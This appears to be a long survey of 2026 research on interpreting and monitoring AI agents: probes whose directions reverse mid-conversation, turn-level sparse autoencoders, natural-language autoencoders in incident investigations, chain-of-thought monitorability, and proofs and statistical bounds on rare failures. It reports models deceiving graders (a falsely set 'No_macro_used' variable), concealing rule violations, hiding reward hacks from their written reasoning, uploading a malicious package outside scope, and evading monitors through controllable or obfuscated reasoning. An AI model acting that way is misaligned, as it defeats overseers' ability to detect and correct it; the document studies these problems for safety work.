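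The procedure guarantees at most a 10% chance of labeling a successful step a failure, and at most a 10% chance of labeling a failing step a success. This guarantee assumes that the new step and the calibration steps are independent draws from the same distribution, which may not be true if the agent's memory or environment has changed since calibration.

The guarantee covers only the labels. It doesn't bound the probe's errors or establish that the model represents success along the direction the probe finds. Kaur and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy separately. In ScienceWorld, it ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of task and from 73% to 100% on new ones, apart from one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%.

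These results suggest that probes can follow an agent's progress through a task, including some tasks it hasn't seen. But every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 examples per test would produce. If the test sets were that small, many of the differences between layers could be noise. Steering the ScienceWorld agent toward "success" at its third step improved accuracy by only 1.1%, compared with 6.8% from training the model further.

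### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe that works on short prompts may fail later in a conversation because the direction it reads no longer represents the same thing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, gave the model each question once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then trained a probe on these activations to separate true answers from false ones.

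Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q. The researchers summarized how well the probe separated the answers with:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers score as more factual overall. A negative margin means the direction has reversed.

A very simple prompt reversed the probe's scores. The user declared that it was "opposite day", and two examples followed in which the model gave false answers. On new questions, the probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It might have been detecting which answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that distinguished true answers from false ones in both.

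Even this sturdier direction reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model was conscious and another about chakras, in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but one the researchers held with Gemma itself had a similar effect.

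The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions, but from 86% to 36% on questions about its consciousness (counting the researchers' answers as correct) and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. So the probe was tracking a real change in the model's behavior.

Lampinen and colleagues think the direction depends on the role the model is playing. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories produced much less change than conversations. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion one, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

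A probe like this is least reliable when an inspector most needs it, because a monitor designed to detect when the model asserts something it represents as false could fail to raise an alarm once a conversation has led the model into a role that asserts the falsehood. Routine checks might also miss the problem. If the inspector tested the probe midway through the conversation with general science questions, it would pass, because its readings reversed only on questions related to the conversation's topic.

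Something similar could happen to the billing agent. A probe for "this test failure is new" might work at the start of a session and fail after the agent has read several notes calling the test harmless. Nobody has shown this in a coding session. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones. They also read the activations after supplying an answer, so their results don't show whether this direction causes the model's answers. In separate experiments, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation, so a steering method validated on short prompts may need rechecking later in a run.

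### One set of features per turn

Long runs also produce too many features for anyone to read. A sparse autoencoder with 128 active features per token produces 64,000 feature activations for a 500-token reply. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduced this to 128 by averaging the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model. If a turn has T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T, the autoencoder learns to rebuild:

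x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual words and keeps properties that persist through the message. The researchers trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of chatbot conversations. In one example, the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. One of the strongest turn-level features was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

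A summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a broader comparison of turn-level and ordinary features, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Sonnet chose the turn-level features as the better complete description of a message 77% of the time. Using the features to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-level features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words. The turn-level features remained useful on messages 150 times longer than the average in training.

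The two kinds of autoencoder aren't interchangeable. Der and colleagues measured error as a share of the activations' squared length, so always outputting zeros gives an error of 1. On averaged activations, the turn-level autoencoder had an error of 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary one. On individual tokens, the turn-level autoencoder's error was 1.799, worse than outputting zeros.

Averaging also hides brief events. A feature active at only one token in a 1,000-token message contributes a thousandth of its strength to the average. An inspector could learn from the average that a long message was careless or confident in tone, but could easily miss a single decision to approve a refund. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary chat, so its performance on long messages is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that it works on agent runs full of tool calls.

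### Reading a run in words

Natural language autoencoders have been used more often on transcripts with tool calls. The case in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 although its rigged tool returned 492 came from a pre-release audit. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In this transcript, its standing instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

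The descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but not until the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive the user.

They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original question. The model's answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This supports the explanation of where 491 came from. It doesn't test the conclusion about deception, which depends on something being absent from the earlier descriptions, and those descriptions can be incomplete.

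In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task during training. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, though anyone reading the script could see that this was false. The descriptions of its internal activity indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, which it didn't mention in its written output.

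Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested without writing this down. Describing every token of a long transcript would take too much computation, so they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. Another model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as "aware" if any of the 50 indicated that Opus 4.6 was aware of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

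As a control, the researchers applied the measure to 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. On actual tests, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 cases. In 7 of those 10, the model had never written that it suspected a test. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that the descriptions detect something related to awareness of testing. The researchers caution that the rates are useful only for comparisons, because the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

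The measure failed on a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Here the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the 50-token measure detected it. Part of the explanation is sampling. If a remark takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, the chance that a sample of 50 includes any of them is about:

1 − (1 − 40/4,000)^50 ≈ 40%

In a 50,000-token run, the chance would be only about 4%. But sampling doesn't explain everything. The researchers also checked the descriptions for tokens right next to the written remark and found no awareness there either, so a larger sample might also have missed it. The written text was the better evidence here, although in other tests the descriptions showed awareness when the text didn't.

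### Internal evidence in an incident investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. The investigators wanted to know whether the model's internal state matched that description.

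Most of the evidence came from the model's behavior. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs at only about 1% of its actions. When the investigators replayed one decision point with added evidence that the system was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as before.

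The investigators then applied two interpretability tools to the transcript. One measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Sentences that called the environment simulated contained no hedges such as "probably" or "perhaps", but their activations resembled those for such words at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

The other tool was a natural language autoencoder, which describes the model's activations in words. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating it was real, with no similar language in the nearby text. This is suggestive, but hard to interpret without knowing how often the descriptions would call a simulated environment real. The environment was real, so the verbalizer, the component that writes the descriptions, could also have inferred this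 from details in the activations even if Mythos 5 never had.

The investigators also asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could cause real harm. In 103 of the 2,430 answers that said they could not (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was inventing a justification to continue. Anthropic notes that the descriptions may only have summarized what the model was writing, which was an argument that the environment was simulated.

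When investigators studied another incident, involving an unreleased research model, they asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it wouldn't, then continued anyway. The descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of these answers, and in none of the comparison answers, where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison group may have been too small for this difference to mean much. If it consisted of the 15 remaining answers in which the model said it wouldn't continue, the same 5% rate would produce no cases about half the time.

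Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The internal evidence agreed with the behavioral experiments, but the case for biased reasoning would have been nearly as strong without it.

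Internal readings have been more useful when they led investigators to something they could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. There is no comparable record of what Mythos 5 believed about its environment.

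## What logs, memory files and written reasoning show, and what they leave out

People can also directly read an agent's tool-call logs, memory files and written reasoning. Some researchers argue that interpretability research should focus much more on these records, because agents often fail through a sequence of steps, while most existing methods explain one output at a time.

### The case for explaining whole trajectories

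In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) accept that current methods work on single components, but argue that even together, explanations of the components don't explain a failure. An investigator might have attention weights from the model and a list of commands from the tools, but there is no common scale for comparing a suspicious weight with a suspicious command.

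Errors can take several steps to surface. In one example, a misreading at one step narrows the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure at the seventh step. An investigator who examines only the last step may find it reasonable given what the agent believed by then. A deployed system also serves many users at once, so the investigator first has to separate the failed request's records from thousands of overlapping ones.

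Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP, a popular way of dividing credit, also fails here. It measures how much performance changes when a component is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the components. Suppose an agent has a model, memory and tools, and fails completely if any one is missing. Only the last component added makes a difference, and each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit no matter what went wrong in a particular run. This is a good objection to removing whole components, but it doesn't apply to replacing one line of memory with a corrected line, because the agent still works in both versions.

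The paper's proposals are fairly concrete:

- Platforms for running agents should include tools that trace causes across steps and keep simultaneous requests apart. Researchers should check these tools on test systems with deliberately engineered failures.
- Researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, instead of by how accurately they represent a model's internals.
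- Regulators should ask for evidence about sequences of decisions and about how components work together, since every component could pass its own audit and the system could still fail.

*Position*, a paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develops the argument. It proposes a framework with five layers of interpretability, including behavior, internal mechanisms, coordination and safety, and applies them at five stages of a system's deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs continuously, and an incident triggers deeper analysis. The researchers' slides give the example of a system for palliative care referrals. The behavioral layer flags a drift in the referrals, the middle layers trace it to how the system weighted its memories and handed over cases, and the last layer checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician.

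Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a standard record for each run that would include a summary of the plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it no longer matches if someone edits the file. Hashes can therefore reveal tampering, but they can't show whether the original contents were true.

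There is little evidence for these proposals. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* reports no experiments, and Raza and colleagues say their survey offers no new empirical validation. The palliative care example illustrates how the framework would work but doesn't compare it with an engineer reading ordinary logs. Zhu and colleagues' own standard is whether investigators diagnose more failures correctly with the new tools than without them.

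*Atlas* (2026) describes a workspace that links an agent's results to the steps that produced them and to the research goal. In a user study, fourteen researchers reported that it made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less taxing. But these are self-reports, and people can feel that they understand a run while being wrong about why it failed. A different system, *ATLAS* (2026), uses records of agents carrying out penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a computer system) to learn a diagram of the states the agents move through. Such a diagram could help a monitor notice unusual behavior, but the *ATLAS* researchers have not yet tested whether users find it understandable.

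The argument that single-step explanations miss many failures is convincing even without these studies. The proposal to stop judging explanations by their accuracy is riskier, because an inaccurate explanation can help people anticipate common failures but mislead them about a rare one.

### One wrong note, followed through the records

Suppose that a few days after the billing agent fixes the double-click bug, customers complain that the program is refusing legitimate refunds. The company has a log that gives a session and step number for every event. An engineer searches it for the refund test and finds this:

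| Session, step | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12, step 31 | The refund test fails with the message "token expired" |
| 12, step 33 | The same test passes on a second run |
| 12, step 40 | The agent writes in its notes that the test sometimes fails because of a clock problem and is safe to ignore |
| 19, step 1 | The harness loads the notes into the context |
| 19, step 22 | After the agent's change, the test fails with the message "refund refused: repeated request" |
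| 19, step 26 | The agent saves the change to the repository |

This is an invented case, but the log shows several things that would be hard to learn from activations. The agent, not a user or an attacker, wrote the note. It did so before it changed the payment code, so the note can't have been about the new failure. The log also shows that the error entered at step 40, when the agent wrote a general rule based on one expired token and left out the error message that would have shown when the rule applied. The test worked properly both times, and the harness loaded the notes exactly as written.

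The notes file alone wouldn't show this history. Zhu and colleagues complain that existing tools don't show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. Here, steps 40 and 1 connect the two sessions. A process that rewrites memory between sessions, like Anthropic's dreaming, could break that connection by merging the line with others, unless the store keeps the old versions.

It is less clear who was responsible. The failure probably would not have happened if the agent had written a narrower note, if the harness had marked the note as a week old, or if the agent had compared the two error messages in session 19. The log supports all three explanations, and choosing among them depends partly on what the company expects each component to do.

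The log also doesn't prove that the note affected the decision. The agent might have skipped the refund test because the bug report didn't mention refunds. To find out, the engineer could restore the state at step 22 and let the agent continue from there many times, with the note in its context in some runs and deleted in others. If the agent investigated the failure in 17 of 20 runs without the note and in 4 of 20 runs with it, that would be strong evidence that the note mattered.

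Such replays are possible but imperfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The researchers kept each earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. A judge model shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. An agent that suspects a replay might treat a failing test differently.

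Even a perfect replay wouldn't show why the model relied on the note. It might never have compared the error messages. It might have compared them and wrongly concluded that both came from the clock. Or it might have recognized a new failure and used the note as an excuse to finish. All three would produce the same log and could produce the same replay results, but only the last suggests dishonesty. Telling them apart requires evidence about the model's reasoning in session 19.

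### Why a model may need to write its reasoning down

Memory files are informative partly because the agent depends on them to carry anything from one session to the next. Written reasoning has a similar role within a session because of how language models compute.

At each layer, a standard model processes a token using only the previous layer's results for that token and earlier ones. The longest chain of dependent steps therefore has about as many steps as the model has layers, however long the prompt is. Writing a token extends the chain, because the model feeds the token back into its first layer and can build on it. With L layers and T written tokens, the chain can have up to about L × T steps.

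If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model's layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to produce the answer, so a person who reads them is reading part of the computation. This gives written reasoning an advantage over an explanation the model gives afterward, which doesn't help produce the answer. The argument would be weaker for a model that passed its activations through the same layers several times before writing anything.

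Written reasoning has been very useful for detecting misbehavior. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to look for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected tool result. In its written reasoning, the agent recognized a rule and a way to comply with it, but then broke the rule and discussed concealing this from the user. Its final answer did conceal the violation, so someone who read only that answer would have missed it.

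Written reasoning is good evidence that a model considered something. If the text doesn't mention a consideration, that is harder to interpret, because a model may need to write out its work on a hard problem but not its reason for an easy decision. A person can decide to ignore a failing test in seconds, so a capable model could probably make that decision without writing anything.

Longer written reasoning isn't necessarily more informative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was prevented from writing any reasoning, but a string of counting numbers was added to each question. With 500 numbers, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained nothing about the problem, but they presumably gave the model extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Some of the benefit of a long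 text can therefore come from having more tokens, regardless of their content.

### How much models can do without writing

The same researchers estimated how difficult a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. They used 37 benchmarks, mostly with short answers, and told the model to begin its reply with the final answer. They then estimated its time horizon, meaning how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

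For Astra this was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and plausibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it was 3 minutes. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate for Astra is rough because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to find its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This assumption seems reasonable, but it lowered the estimate from about 150 minutes to 19.

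The increase doesn't depend on the imaginary tasks. On competition mathematics, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra, and on one set of abstract puzzles it rose from 1% to 55%. Astra still failed most sudoku and crossword questions without written reasoning, and the time horizon for 80% success was only about a minute and a half. A monitor that reads written reasoning may therefore still see much of what goes into a long and difficult plan, if the plan has to work reliably. It is less likely to see a quick decision, and the range of decisions that count as quick is growing.

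### How OpenAI measured what a monitor can see

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by having another model read records of their work and answer questions about what they did. The questions were of three kinds:

- Intervention: after the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, can the monitor tell whether it influenced the answer?
- Process: where a problem has only a few possible solutions, can the monitor tell which steps the model took?
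- Outcome: can the monitor predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task?

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

The researchers gave the monitor the written reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, the scores for Astra were lower than for Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length.

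The comparison doesn't establish that a developer could fix the problem by making the model write more. A model that writes at length without being told to may be working on a task that requires it, and text produced to meet a minimum length might not contain the missing evidence.

On two tests, the gap remained even in longer reasoning. In one, changing a patient's stated opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. In a test with coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra's shorter reasoning often described the workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. Either way, a monitor that checks for an admission of cheating won't find one in such reasoning.

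However, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. On a third test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them clumsily. With access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use, the monitor still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

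Astra also behaved better than Sol in the coding simulation, with 34 flags for serious misbehavior against 73. The monitor that raised these flags can read the reasoning, so part of the decrease could be due to less revealing reasoning. That probably doesn't explain most of the decrease, because serious actions such as deleting data or disabling a safeguard would also appear in the tool calls.

Written reasoning remained informative on some difficult tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, the written reasoning in every run included discussion of the permitted scope, but Astra often went on to attack targets outside it.

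### Reasoning written to order

A model's written reasoning is less trustworthy evidence for a monitor if the model can control how that reasoning looks. OpenAI tested this with a benchmark that pairs questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so models should be compared at equal lengths. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

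In one example, the researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct answer. In another, it had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did, but the text still contained the calculation. This difference fits the argument about when a model needs to write out its reasoning. Recalling a name takes little serial computation, so the text can be about anything, while a calculation limits what the text can contain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

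The benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, so a high score doesn't mean the model disguises its reasoning in ordinary use. The trend is also less simple than OpenAI's three models suggest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models, and that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Some of the apparent decline in 2026 may therefore be an older problem that researchers have only begun to measure.

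Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. That figure can include cases where the model also wrote its suspicion down, so it doesn't measure how much the written reasoning left out.

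### When training changes the text but not the behavior

Training can make written reasoning less revealing even if nobody intends it to. Cheng quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the text of the reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent. But features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

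These figures measure different things, and a rough calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose the 26% increase in suspicious features means that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 1,000 hacks at the beginning, the run would then look like this:

| | Beginning | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Taken silently | 112 | 459 |

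Hacks left out of the written reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned there fell by only 10%. Someone tracking the suspicious words would have seen an apparent 61% improvement while the model was cheating more. A careful reader would have done better, since the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end.

In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the text therefore probably caused the change in the other run, although this compares two runs and a larger model might respond differently.

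Training may distort a model's written reasoning even when that reasoning isn't graded. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained language models in toy environments and penalized only their final outputs. When the penalty was for admitting a certain kind of cheating, the admission disappeared from the reasoning too. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. Indirect pressure from grading the outputs could be the cause, but nobody has shown this, and OpenAI is still investigating.

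## Proofs and statistical estimates that bound unexamined behavior

Inspectors who read a system's logs, notes files or activations get direct evidence only about the parts they read. To draw conclusions about the rest, they need a further argument. A proof can cover every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. A statistical estimate can cover unexamined runs if they resemble the examined ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is also trying to estimate a network's behavior directly from its weights, without proving that the estimate is right.

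### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a tiny language-model-style network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The network has one layer, with one attention head and no feed-forward block. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

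The crudest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible four-number inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but adding a fifth number to the input would make the proof more than 64 times as long. The researchers wanted proofs that a computer could check with much less arithmetic.

The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and that the model copies what it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, they could prove that a model gets an input right whenever it gets a related set of simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. Other proofs reduce the computation further by replacing parts of the weights with a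 simple description and assuming the worst about whatever the description leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a careful error bound | 2 million | 63.3% |
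| The same, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All five guarantees hold for the same models, whose actual accuracy is 99.92%. The shorter proofs guarantee less than that because of what the explanation leaves out and how crudely the proof handles it. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for models whose attention scores fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge interpretability research, therefore treats such proofs as a test of explanations. Replacements that happen to suit a circuit can raise its ordinary faithfulness score, but they can't raise the guarantee if the proof always uses the worst replacements.

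Assuming the worst also causes the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in the product a single direction is about 620 times as strong as the next. The weaker directions are harmless. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

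Suppose 1,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01 from the score of the correct answer, which leads by 3. If the signs are random, the terms typically add up to about 0.3, and the model is almost always right. If every sign is negative, they add up to −10 and the model is wrong. To rule out the second case, a proof has to show why the signs are not mostly negative. If the noise has no structure, there may be no short way to show this. The researchers suspect that this problem is common and gets worse as errors pass through more layers.

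They repeated the work on another 604 models with inputs of other lengths, but these also had only one layer. The literature was still small a year later, when *Evaluating Explanations* cited three papers on the method. No one is close to a comparable proof for a large model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of math problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works. Proving a bound on the rate would be even harder. The proof of the billing agent's refund limit avoided this difficulty because it used no facts about the network.

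### What a set of clean tests rules out

Without a proof, the company can run the agent many times and count failures. Suppose it sees none in n independent runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The rule of three comes from finding the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

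After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the agent then does a million runs a day, the tests are compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need three million clean runs. At an hour each, that is about 340 years of agent time, though many copies can run at once.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of 3,000-run tests would show no failures. The 95% doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. That probability would also depend on what the company believed about the rate before testing. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

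The rule also covers only the failures that somebody notices. If the checker catches a fraction d of all failures, the chance of n clean reports is (1 − dp)^n and the bound becomes 3/(dn). A checker that catches half of all failures doubles the bound to 0.2%. d might be close to zero for a failure such as a convincing lie, and then 3,000 clean reports would barely limit the possible failure rate. Tests with planted faults are used partly to estimate d.

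### Behavior of a type nobody has seen

The rule of three requires a definition of failure. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for can ask instead how often the agent will do something of a type that hasn't come up before. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed an estimate for this. Sort n runs into types of behavior and let N₁ be the number of types that appear exactly once. Then:

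chance that the next run is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/n

If one run is removed from a sample of n, its type is missing from the remaining runs only if that type appeared exactly once. If N₁ types appeared exactly once, this is true of N₁ of the n runs, so the next run should show an unseen type with a probability of about N₁/n. For example, if 120 types appear exactly once in 10,000 runs, about 1.2% of future runs will show an unseen type, or 12,000 a day at a million runs a day. The total probability of all unseen types is called the missing mass.

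The 12,000 surprises could be harmless, and they could all be of one type or of thousands. The estimate depends heavily on how the inspector sorts the runs. If two runs count as the same type only when their transcripts match word for word, nearly all 10,000 runs will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the only types are "finished" and "didn't finish", the estimate will be zero. If the inspector puts honest and dishonest reports in the same type, the first dishonest report won't count as new.

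Used carefully, though, the estimate can help a company decide whether to keep testing. If the number of types of behavior seen only once is still high after 10,000 runs, that is a warning even if every run so far was fine.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are rarer than one in the number of runs anyone can afford. Importance sampling handles this by drawing samples from a different source where the failure is common and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for harmful answers to a fixed question. They steered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the steered version, and computed:

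estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q(x) is the steered model's. Suppose a tenth of the steered answers are harmful and the original model is a thousand times less likely than the steered model to write each of them. The original model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and overall they matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

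Testing a model on only one answer per question can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most probable next token. When researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

Rewording a question could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B was estimated to answer harmfully about once in eight million tries when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% of the time when asked about the "leading method" to encourage xenophobic stances. That was the highest estimate among 25 ordinary rewordings written by another model, none of which attempted a jailbreak.

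*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no steered model. It samples only from the original model and keeps shifting effort toward half-written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

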